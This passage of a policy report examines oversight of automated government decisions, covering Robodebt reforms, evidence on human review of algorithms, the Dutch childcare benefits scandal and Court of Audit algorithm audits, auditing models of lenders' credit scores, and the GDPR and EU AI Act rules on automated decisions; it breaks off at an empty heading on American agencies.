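The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, under which people would have a clear route to review, departments would explain the process in plain language on their websites, and business rules and algorithms would be published so that independent experts could examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit the technical workings and fairness of automated decisions. The commission further recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation, and that the Department of Social Services finalise draft legal opinions within three months or record why it hasn't. One departmental lawyer had agreed under questioning that unfavourable advice could stay in draft.

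In November 2023 the government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the successor to DHS. The remaining one would have ended the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. The anti-corruption agency reported in 2026 that the government had made the recommended changes to budget proposals and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman.

Reform of the law on automated decisions has been much slower. Public consultation on the legal framework closed in January 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the government had asked the attorney-general to lead the framework's development. By November there was still no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in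 September. It would require risk assessments and explanations, and generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The House was still considering the bill in November.

Most agencies also say little about what they automate. The information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies legally authorised to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reported that only four disclosed doing so, nine mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten said nothing. One agency stated that it used no AI without human oversight, but other evidence showed that it calculated fees automatically. The office wants agencies to disclose everything from simple calculators to machine learning. This breadth is necessary because a register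 limited to AI would have left out Robodebt.

Meanwhile, automation has spread in other welfare programmes. In November 2025 the government made an algorithm mandatory for setting older people's level of home care. A human assessor collects the information, but can't override the result. Some people whose health had worsened received a lower classification when they asked for reassessment. By July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not yet approved it. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that parliament passed a disability insurance bill in August despite concern about automation. The bill allowed computers to make decisions that involve discretion or evaluation.

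### Whether people catch a tool's mistakes

Letting an assessor override an algorithm helps only if the assessor can tell good results from bad ones, and the evidence that people can do this is mixed. Green (2021) reviewed it in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and concluded that people generally can't do so reliably. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the tool would release, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black.

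A tool can also change what officials pay attention to. Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran an online experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government home-improvement loans. Seeing a risk score made participants in the loans group more cautious about risk in general, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The score improved their predictions, but it also made the loan programme stricter without anyone having decided that it should be.

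Researchers in the Netherlands tested for automation bias, which means following a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, and selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the first experiment, 605 people assessed teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers attributed the prediction to an algorithm for some participants and to a human expert for others. The prediction had no more influence when it was attributed to the algorithm.

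A second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. A third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither problem. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

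These experiments are good evidence that people do not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. They are weaker evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, since people who trusted both equally and too much would have produced the same result. A scandal is also an unreliable safeguard, because its effect on officials may wear off.

### When human review makes a bad tool look safe

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, so an agency can comply by having someone approve every result without reading it. Others leave the final decision to an official's discretion. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight by a person who understands the tool, can overrule it and considers other evidence. Green argues that even these requirements are poorly supported, because explanations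 can increase people's trust in wrong answers and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

More broadly, he argues that such rules can do harm by legitimising flawed tools. A promise that a person will check the output makes critics less likely to ask whether the agency should use the tool at all. It also shifts blame from the officials who chose the tool to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had made a serious mistake, but their superiors had chosen the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

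The manual version of Robodebt that DHS ran in 2015 supports Green's argument. Staff did the work that software later took over, and they still raised debts from the employer's figure when recipients didn't respond. Human involvement didn't make averaging accurate or lawful, and a rule against fully automated decisions would have allowed this version to continue.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff managed to override many of a risk tool's errors. The Australian aged-care tool also shows the cost of removing discretion altogether. Green accepts that cost, and doesn't propose leaving algorithms unsupervised. The remaining disagreement is about when review does more good than harm, which depends partly on how bad the tool is. If a tool gets a share $e$ of cases wrong, and a reviewer overturns a share $c$ of its wrong results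 and a share $w$ of its right ones, review reduces the number of errors only when

$$c\,e>w\,(1-e)$$

When a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one. When it is wrong in half of cases, any reviewer who does better than chance will reduce errors. Review therefore looks most useful for the worst tools, but Green argues that an agency should repair those or stop using them. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If wrongly charging someone $5,525 is worse than failing to collect a genuine debt of that size, a reviewer who cancels too many debts may still do more good than harm.

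Review is much more likely to work when the reviewer has information the tool lacks. DHS officers under the old system could obtain payslips, which distinguish an honest worker from one who hid earnings, but a second official who saw only the yearly total could not tell the two apart. Reviewers also need enough time to use that information and the authority to act on it, which the aged-care assessors had lost. Some experiments have found that people do better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

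Allegheny County requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green lists this among the practices that researchers should evaluate. The obvious risk is that reviewers will agree with the tool because doing so is easier. An agency could measure this effect by slipping cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work and recording how often they overturn wrong and right results. Few agencies currently know these two rates, $c$ and $w$.

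Green would require agencies to do such work before adopting a tool. They would have to publish a justification for using it, including evidence that any planned review is effective, and get public approval before proceeding. He would rely mainly on algorithms only where a decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy. Benefit entitlement followed fairly fixed rules, but averaging wasn't trustworthy. In such cases he recommends mostly human decisions, with algorithms helping where research shows a benefit, which is close to what DHS did before 2015. In its published justification, DHS would have had to explain how the software turned yearly income into fortnightly income. Whiteford or a welfare lawyer could then have spotted the error before the first letter went out, although a department prepared to mislead Cabinet might also have misled the public.

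## How Dutch public auditors examine government algorithms

The Robodebt royal commission asked Australia to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. The Dutch national audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), already does some of this work. It published a framework for examining government algorithms in 2021, the year a scandal over childcare benefits brought down the Dutch government.

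### The childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013, the Dutch tax authority's benefits department used a risk model to choose which benefit applications its staff would check by hand. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) describes how staff started with the applications most likely to contain errors and handled as many as they had time for.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Suppose staff only have time to investigate applications that score above 70, and foreign nationality adds five points. If a Dutch family and a foreign family have the same income, childcare and paperwork, and each would otherwise score 67, only the foreign family is investigated, because its score rises to 72. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. The department stopped using the model that July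 because the model didn't comply with privacy law.

Staff could also discriminate without the model. The consultancy PwC found messages inside the tax authority in which people judged the risk of fraud by nationality and appearance.

A separate practice made the investigations ruinous by letting the department reclaim the entire benefit if parents couldn't account for part of their childcare costs. Suppose a family spends €12,500 on childcare, receives €10,000 towards it and can't document €500 of the spending. The family would owe €400 (80% of the €500) under a proportional rule, but €10,000 under the all-or-nothing approach. Many families fell deeply into debt. According to DutchNews.nl (2021), the human rights group Amnesty International said that parents had no effective remedy against the discrimination and got lost in opaque legal procedures.

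A parliamentary inquiry later found that the highest administrative court had approved the all-or-nothing approach for years despite knowing its consequences, and that parliament had passed poor laws and failed to correct them, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). An algorithm audit of the risk model could have found the nationality input, but it would have missed the repayment practice unless the auditors had also asked what happened to people after the model selected them.

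### A framework with five perspectives

National audit offices had little guidance on how to examine an algorithm, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* in the INTOSAI Journal, which their international organisation publishes. The Dutch government also had no set of basic requirements for algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one with help from experts inside and outside government, tested it on three algorithms and published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021).

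The framework has five perspectives. Four of them consist of questions, each tied to a risk:

| Perspective | An example of what auditors ask | The risk behind the question |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Has the agency recorded its agreements with outside suppliers? | The experts who built the algorithm leave, and nobody else can control it |
| Model and data | Does anyone compare what goes in with what comes out? | The software doesn't process the data as intended |
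| Privacy | Does the agency collect only the personal data it needs? | It gathers or uses data disproportionately |
| IT controls | Do staff lose access when they leave or change jobs? | Someone without permission reaches the algorithm |

The framework assesses the fifth perspective, ethics, only through questions under the other headings. It links these questions to the principles of respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency. For example, the question of whether the data contain unwanted bias also tests fairness.

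This breadth is useful because a statistically sound algorithm can still be open to tampering by a former employee. But the questions about bias set no numerical limit, so auditors must judge what bias counts as unwanted.

### Testing nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covered only algorithms in use at the time. The auditors looked for ones that greatly affected people or firms and that agencies seemed most likely to be using badly. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and techniques. Because they deliberately chose risky algorithms, the failure rate they found doesn't apply to Dutch government algorithms as a whole.

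The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it limited every risk in the framework and to provide supporting documents. They also held interviews and looked at the models. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the organisation could respond before the rating was final. An ineffective control left a high risk unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important element.

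Three of the nine passed:

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Pass | – |
| Fine collection agency | Matches number plates to names and addresses | Pass | – |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments worth checking | Pass | – |
| Enterprise Agency | Scores firms' applications for pandemic support | Fail | IT controls |
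| Tax authority's benefits department | Helps assess applications for rent benefit | Fail | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Fail | IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Fail | No bias check, no privacy impact assessment, unnecessary data, IT controls |
| Justice ministry's migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of the same foreign national | Fail | Poor control over outsourced work, IT controls |
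| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Fail | Poor control over outsourced work, no privacy impact assessment, unknown inputs, IT controls |

None of the six organisations that failed could show that only the right staff could see the data or change the algorithm. Someone who can alter the code for state pensions unnoticed can change the pensions of many people. The Court had been reporting poor IT controls across government for years.

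Most of the organisations also ran no checks for bias, and they didn't always have the expertise to do so. The Court therefore couldn't rule out that some of the algorithms treated certain groups unfairly. It explains how this can happen even if nobody enters a sensitive characteristic. For example, if an agency used to pursue hidden live-in partners more vigorously than other kinds of benefit fraud, a model trained on its records will be better at finding this kind of fraud. If women commit it more often, the model will send investigators to more women, and women will then account for more of the recorded violations.

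The benefits department has to know whether an applicant for rent benefit is Dutch or has a residence permit, because the law requires one or the other. Removing nationality from every algorithm therefore wouldn't be sensible. In the childcare case, however, the department used nationality to decide whom to suspect.

### Traffic fines and pandemic support

When a camera records a speeding car, the fine collection agency's algorithm uses the number plate to look up the owner's name and address in the vehicle authority's register. The main risk is that the register, which the agency doesn't control, is wrong or unavailable. The Court of Audit found that the agency had a written agreement with the vehicle authority on the quality of its service, regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions, and controlled who could access the system. The algorithm passed because the agency had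 dealt with the foreseeable ways it could go wrong. It could pass without the auditors counting how many fines reached the wrong person.

During the pandemic, the Enterprise Agency paid part of the fixed costs of firms that had lost revenue, and it had to pay quickly without inviting fraud. Its algorithm compared each application with other government records, such as tax returns. If the sum was small and nothing looked wrong, the algorithm approved the application without review by an official, and the firm received the money within five days. Large, complex or suspicious applications went to an official, along with a note on what to check, such as contradictory figures. Applications from firms that had previously misused the scheme always went to manual review. The algorithm never rejected an application by itself.

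This division of labour is well designed in one respect, because the machine can approve applications but can't reject them. The system failed mainly on IT controls, but the auditors also found that the agency had built its experience into new versions of the algorithm without properly analysing how applications compared with what it awarded. It therefore didn't know whether it was approving and rejecting the right firms. An official's review can correct a false positive, but nobody reviews automatic approvals, so the agency would need random checks, like the Internal Revenue Service's, to find out how many are mistaken.

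The state secretary for digitisation responded to the audit by having technology and privacy officers judge whether agencies could responsibly keep using the six algorithms that had failed. The officers thought the agencies could do so for the time being. Several organisations disputed the conclusions of the Netherlands Court of Audit, which called the reactions of the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying.

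### From nine algorithms to 433

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they had and counted 433 systems, including ones the organisations had dropped. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. About two-thirds of the systems mainly helped with internal work, such as turning speech into text.

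The organisations hadn't weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system was performing as expected, sometimes because they had never set a goal for it. They had also abandoned 82 systems that they said had performed as expected or better, for reasons such as a lack of staff to develop them further.

Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, appeared in the Dutch algorithm register, a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The register, which also covers algorithms that aren't AI, had 675 entries at the start of 2025. In its *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom called for compulsory registration and for municipalities to publish their impact assessments. It rejected the argument that this would give away sensitive information. That seems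 right for an algorithm's purpose and test results, but a fraud model's exact thresholds are sensitive, as the tax cases show.

A register can also mislead if agencies misjudge their own systems. The EU's AI law sets strict requirements for high-risk AI, and the Court of Audit pointed out that organisations can avoid them by not rating a system as high-risk. The organisations rated most of their systems as minimal risk. These ratings could be correct despite the incentive, since most of the systems did office work. Auditors could check by rating a random sample themselves and comparing the results.

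The Court has continued to examine individual algorithms in its yearly audits. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) has a chapter on iTrechter, a police system that uses profiles to search for patterns in data. The Court also answered questions from members of parliament about the system, which appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The police had objective grounds for the characteristics in the profiles that auditors examined, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. They had done nothing about indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion mainly affects one group. They also hadn't carried out a privacy impact assessment. A public prosecutor reviewed the reasons for each profile, but for about half of them the police hadn't explicitly explained why they needed the personal data.

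Part of the software was so old that the police couldn't always show that it met normal security standards, and they plan to replace it. The police's crime-prediction system had also lacked a bias check and a privacy impact assessment in 2022. This suggests that the first audit hadn't changed how the police manage algorithms in general, though it doesn't show that they ignored a specific recommendation, because the two systems are different.

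### What auditors can see

The Court works mostly from documents and interviews, with some access to the models themselves. Each kind of access reveals certain faults and leaves others hidden:

| Access | What an auditor can detect | A fault the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A missing contract, purpose or impact assessment | Code that doesn't do what the documents describe |
| Outputs alone | Different selection rates for different groups | Equal selection rates with unequal errors |
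| Test queries | A change in the result when one input changes | A fault in a rare combination nobody tries |
| Code and data | Forbidden inputs, wrong formulas, unrepresentative data | Labels that misdescribe what happened |
| Outcomes in the world | Wrongly charged debts, missed violations | Mistakes in cases nobody followed up |

An auditor needs the results of an agency's investigations, not just a list of the people investigated, to see whether a model judges one group less accurately than another. Suppose an agency uses a model to select 5% of Dutch applicants and 5% of foreign applicants for investigation. It finds that four in five of the selected Dutch applicants had made an error, compared with only one in five of the selected foreign applicants. The equal selection rates look fair, but the model is much worse at judging foreign applicants.

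With test queries, the auditor invents cases and submits them. Entering one person who had earned a whole year's income in six months would have exposed Robodebt's averaging in minutes. Random queries are poor at finding rare faults, however. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random queries all miss it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000}\approx 0.90$$

An auditor who has read the code can aim the queries at the conditions under which the software behaves differently.

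The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced its passport photo algorithm without clear agreements about it, and couldn't tell which features of a photo the software used. The Court warned that the software might reject photos of people of certain nationalities more often. The office could test this by having trained staff pick several thousand acceptable photos of people with different skin tones and running them through the software. Unequal rejection rates would reveal a problem even if the supplier kept its code secret, though the office would still need the supplier to fix the problem.

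Full access to the code and data isn't enough either, because the labels may be wrong. For example, some of the US taxpayers whose credits were disallowed because they didn't answer letters may have been eligible. Someone has to contact a sample of them to find out.

The 2022 verdicts are therefore mainly about how well agencies control their algorithms. They don't show that the six algorithms that failed harmed people, or that the three that passed produced the right results. The Benefits Intelligence Agency passed for the way it sends alerts to municipalities, but an auditor would have to follow those alerts to the households they concern to know whether they lead to fair decisions.

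### When the builder wants something else

Economists have studied how an auditor with limited time should choose what to examine. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a regulator overseeing a lender that builds a credit-scoring algorithm. The lender wants the most accurate predictions of who will repay. The regulator also cares about other goals, such as equal treatment or limiting losses in a recession. The algorithm is too complex for the regulator to understand fully, so the regulator sees only a summary of how the scores vary with a few chosen variables.

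In an invented version of one of their examples, half of all applicants have defaulted before. Separately, 30% have a home-equity credit line, a loan secured on their house. These borrowers repay more reliably than others in good times but less reliably in a recession, and the regulator is worried about recessions.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Lender's predicted repayment | Prediction the regulator wants |
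|---|---|---|---|
| No past default, no credit line | 35% | 87% | 93% |
| No past default, credit line | 15% | 97% | 83% |
| Past default, no credit line | 35% | 67% | 73% |
| Past default, credit line | 15% | 77% | 63% |

The lender's model gives every type of applicant a different score from the one the regulator would prefer, but a regulator who can look at only one variable can miss this. Past default seems the natural choice, because it accounts for 83% of the variation in the lender's scores. The lender's scores average 90% for people without a past default and 70% for people with one. The regulator's preferred scores have the same averages, so the regulator would see no difference.

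Grouping applicants by whether they have a credit line accounts for only 17% of the variation but shows the entire disagreement between the lender and the regulator. The lender gives applicants with a credit line an average of 87% and those without one 77%, while the regulator wants 73% and 83%.

Blattner and colleagues call an explainer agnostic if it summarises an algorithm's average behaviour, and targeted if it is built around the disagreement. Many existing tools for explaining algorithms are agnostic. They can miss a harmful error because it affects few people, or because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

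The regulator can then use the summary as a constraint. If $x_S$ stands for the variables in the summary, the lender ends up choosing

$$\hat f(x)=x_S'\beta^P+r^A(x)$$

The regulator sets $\beta^P$, which determines how the scores vary with the chosen variables. The lender chooses the remainder, $r^A(x)$, to predict repayment as well as possible. In the example, the regulator gets exactly the scores it wants if the summary uses the credit line, but no improvement if it uses past default.

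The regulator could instead allow only simple models that it can read in full. Where the two sides want different predictions, Blattner and colleagues prove that the complex model with a constraint is better for the regulator whenever

$$\min_{\beta}E\big[(f-f^P-x_{S}'\beta)^2\big]<\min_{\beta}E\big[(f^P-x_{S}'\beta)^2\big]$$

Here $f$ is the most accurate prediction and $f^P$ is the one the regulator wants. The left side is the part of their disagreement that the summary can't capture. The right side is the accuracy lost by reducing the regulator's preferred model to a few variables. The two summaries may use different variables. A simple model is better only when the disagreement is large or too complicated to summarise.

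### What the lending data show

To test the theory, the researchers used about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a complex model on 518 variables to predict who would default within two years, and evaluated it on files not used in training. In the first test, the regulator wanted smaller differences between the scores of minority and other borrowers. Like the researchers who studied the Internal Revenue Service, they had to estimate race and ethnicity from names and addresses. Each summary contained five variables.

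| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average scores | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.6 points | 10.1 points | 0.093 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 points | 6.2 points | 0.110 |
| Complex, agnostic summary | 0.9 points | 4.6 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 points | 4.0 points | 0.103 |

The prediction error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual repayment. The complex models with a constraint were fairer and more accurate than the simple model, so readable rules would have been worse for everyone in this case. The targeted summary also worked better than the agnostic one. The agnostic summary consisted largely of measures of past trouble with debt, such as the share of accounts on which a person had ever fallen behind. The targeted summary also included measures of access to credit, such as average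 card limit, because these better predicted a person's group.

The targeted summary's advantage is smaller than it appears from the approval column. Most of the improvement came from having any constraint at all, and the groups' average scores still differed by 4.0 points under the targeted summary, compared with 4.6 under the agnostic one. The approval gap vanished at one cut-off, a predicted repayment probability of 85%. A lender that used a different cut-off, or used the scores to set interest rates, might still treat the groups differently.

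In the second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. The team assumed that a group resembling 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in bad times and all repay in good times. The constraints reduced the model's error in the recession from 0.178 to 0.156 with either summary. The choice of summary hardly mattered because mostly the same variables predicted ordinary and recession defaults.

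Blattner and colleagues conclude that complex models with a constraint are better for both the regulator and the lender, but their figures for the recession test don't fully support this. The lender weights good times at 80% and bad times at 20%. With those weights, its error is about 0.130 with a complex model under either constraint and 0.123 with a simple model of its own choice. The regulator gains from allowing complexity, but this lender would prefer the simple model.

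Public auditors can apply this idea without adopting the full method. Like an agnostic summary, the Dutch framework covers every aspect of an algorithm, but none in depth. After the childcare scandal, a targeted test of a benefits model would instead start with the variables that best predict nationality and check how strongly the risk scores depend on them, even if nationality is no longer an input.

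This requires the auditor to know which harm to look for and to have data on who belongs to which group. The regulator in the model also knows as much about the borrowers as the lender does, whereas a real agency usually knows far more than its auditor. Auditors therefore still need a broad framework to catch faults that nobody thought to target.

### Limited skills and late arrival

Audit offices arguably have too few people who understand machine learning. The problem is worst in local government, which uses most of the public sector's AI. According to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), the local councils, audit offices, ombudsmen and journalists who are supposed to monitor its use have limited capacity and expertise. The data protection authority has asked the new cabinet to invest in supervisors' capacity and in tools such as the algorithm register (Autoriteit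 Persoonsgegevens).

In the 2022 audit, auditors needed no knowledge of neural networks to discover that an agency didn't know who could change its code, or that a contract said too little about the algorithm. Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, as was Robodebt. Bias tests and complex models do require specialists, but an audit office can hire a few or work with a university, as the US tax authority did.

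Limited capacity is harder to overcome. In February 2025 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties told parliament in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that the Court was examining three algorithms in that year's audit, as in previous years. At that rate, the Court would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems in regular use in 2024, not counting simpler algorithms. The Court can focus on the riskiest systems, but agencies will have to do most of the testing themselves. An audit office could then repeat a few of their tests to check the results.

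The complaint about lateness is also justified. The benefits department used its risk model for more than seven years, and the Court published its framework six months after the department stopped using it. In 2022 the Court excluded pilots, so it examined only algorithms that were already affecting people.

Problems found late also cost more to fix. After the benefits department switched off its model, it needed more staff to check applications. The Social Insurance Bank ran a promising pilot to detect misuse of personal care budgets, but the minister halted it because a national version required a change in the law. By early 2022 the government still hadn't decided whether to propose one. Settling the legal question first would have kept the bank from building something it couldn't use.

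Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish scrutiny before a model is trained, between training and use, and after it enters use. Before the childcare model was trained, someone could have objected to the use of nationality as an input. After training, a test on old applications could have shown whether other variables still made the scores differ by nationality. No one could have seen how many innocent families the model sent to investigators, or what happened to them, until it was in use.

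An audit office doesn't have to carry out the first two checks itself. The Court has invited agencies to use its framework when they develop new algorithms, and it could ask for the results when it later audits them. The later checks are still needed, since a model may deteriorate and staff may use it in ways nobody planned. But outcomes alone are ambiguous. Blattner and colleagues note that a regulator who sees only heavy loan losses can't easily tell a bad model from bad luck. An auditor who also has the earlier test results can do so much more easily.

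## Legal duties and powers over automated decisions

Six algorithms failed an audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit in 2022, and the agencies kept using them. An audit office can publish its findings, but it usually can't order an agency to stop using a model, and it can't reopen the case of someone whose claim the model delayed. Those powers come from other rules, and the European Union, the United States and Canada differ on which public systems their rules cover, what an agency must assess before using a system, who may inspect it, who may order the agency to stop using it and what an affected person can demand.

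### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing a benefit that the law grants has a legal effect.

The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions the person has explicitly consented to, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly rely on legal authorisation, and the regulation's preamble includes monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes such a law may serve. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must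 set out the safeguards.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after seeing a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA hadn't refused anything.

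If a benefits agency's software recommends refusing 100 claims and officials refuse 98 of them, a claimant has a good, though not certain, argument after SCHUFA that the software made the decision. That case involved separate organisations for scoring and deciding, whereas an agency that does both can't shift responsibility to another party. The officials may also have agreed with the software because it was right. The agency would need to show that the officials considered something besides the score. It is also unclear whether being selected for a check affects someone seriously enough for the rules to apply. A frozen refund probably does, but a letter asking for one receipt probably doesn't.

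People subject to these decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case where a phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data was actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough.

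If a family scored by the Dutch childcare benefits model had been told that a Dutch family with the same details would have scored lower, they would have known that the model counted nationality against them. But the model only chose applications for manual checks, so to demand that explanation the family would first have had to establish that Article 22 applied.

A company can't refuse to explain an automated decision just by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. Tax authorities can withhold more, because the GDPR lets national laws restrict access where necessary and proportionate to protect taxation.

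Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand information, enter premises and ban the use of personal data. The Dutch regulator fined the country's tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 over the childcare benefits system. Agencies must also assess the risks before they start certain kinds of processing, including systematic automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal effects. These rules apply whether or not a system uses machine learning, so they would cover a European version of Robodebt's averaging. The GDPR does not protect companies.

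### Which regulatory uses the AI Act calls high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. Systems qualify either because they are part of regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or because their intended use appears on a closed list in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list with examples. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines won't be binding even when final, but authorities will probably follow them.

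Several of the report's cases have a fairly clear place under the draft:

| Use by or for a regulator | On the high-risk list? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging people's benefit claims for possible fraud | Yes | A flag can delay or block a benefit |
| Choosing tax returns for administrative checks | No | The law-enforcement entries cover crime, not administration |
| Profiling people to find suspects in a tax crime | Yes | This is criminal investigation |
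| Screening companies' bids for collusion | No | The tool assesses companies, and the authority acts administratively |
| Checking companies' claims for pandemic costs | No | The benefits entry covers people only |
| Estimating losses on a bank's company loans | No | The credit entry covers people only |
| Forecasting demand to set a tariff, or drafting a rule | No | Neither use appears on the list |

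A system stays on the high-risk list even if an official makes the final decision. A benefits tool that only sends suspicious claims to a case handler is still high-risk. A separate exemption covers narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people. The European Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a case handler who must still review them. It wouldn't exempt a chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about a particular claim, because the answers could determine the result.

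The draft excludes tax remission from the benefits entry, even when it supports people financially, so the classification of a system can depend on whether the support is called a benefit or a tax reduction. The Dutch model would be high-risk, even though a tax authority ran it, because it dealt with childcare benefit. A European version of the US Earned Income Tax Credit would be harder to classify, since it would be partly a tax cut and partly a cash payment.

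Administrative and criminal work are also hard to separate. A routine check can turn up a crime, and a government can't make an offence administrative just by calling it that, because EU courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A tool that leads to very heavy tax surcharges might therefore fall under the law-enforcement entries.

Tax authorities handle enormous numbers of returns and taxpayers can already appeal, which are reasons to spare these authorities the extra duties. But the racial gap Elzayn and colleagues found came from this kind of administrative selection. The US Treasury's inspector general treated five of the Internal Revenue Service's selection tools as "high-impact", while similar tools used only for administrative checks would not be on the European list.

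### Duties that start in 2027

The high-risk duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were originally due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

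Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems introduced before 2 December 2027 comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. A benefits agency that introduces a model on 1 December 2027 therefore has another two years and eight months to comply. If it introduces the model a day later, it must comply immediately, which gives agencies a reason to deploy before the cutoff.

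Once the duties apply, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* also requires a public authority to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents and data and, if testing isn't enough, the source code. They can order corrections or take a system off the market. A person can complain to these authorities, and can ask the public authority that used the system to explain the system's role in an adverse decision and the main reasons for the decision.

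Equality bodies and other rights authorities can also get documents under the amended law, by requesting them from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or agency where necessary. This gives the rights body a partner with technical powers but adds a step that could cause delays.

The amendments also allow organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. This includes bias in systems outside the high-risk list. The European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that score applications for permits and licences.

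### American agencies police themselves

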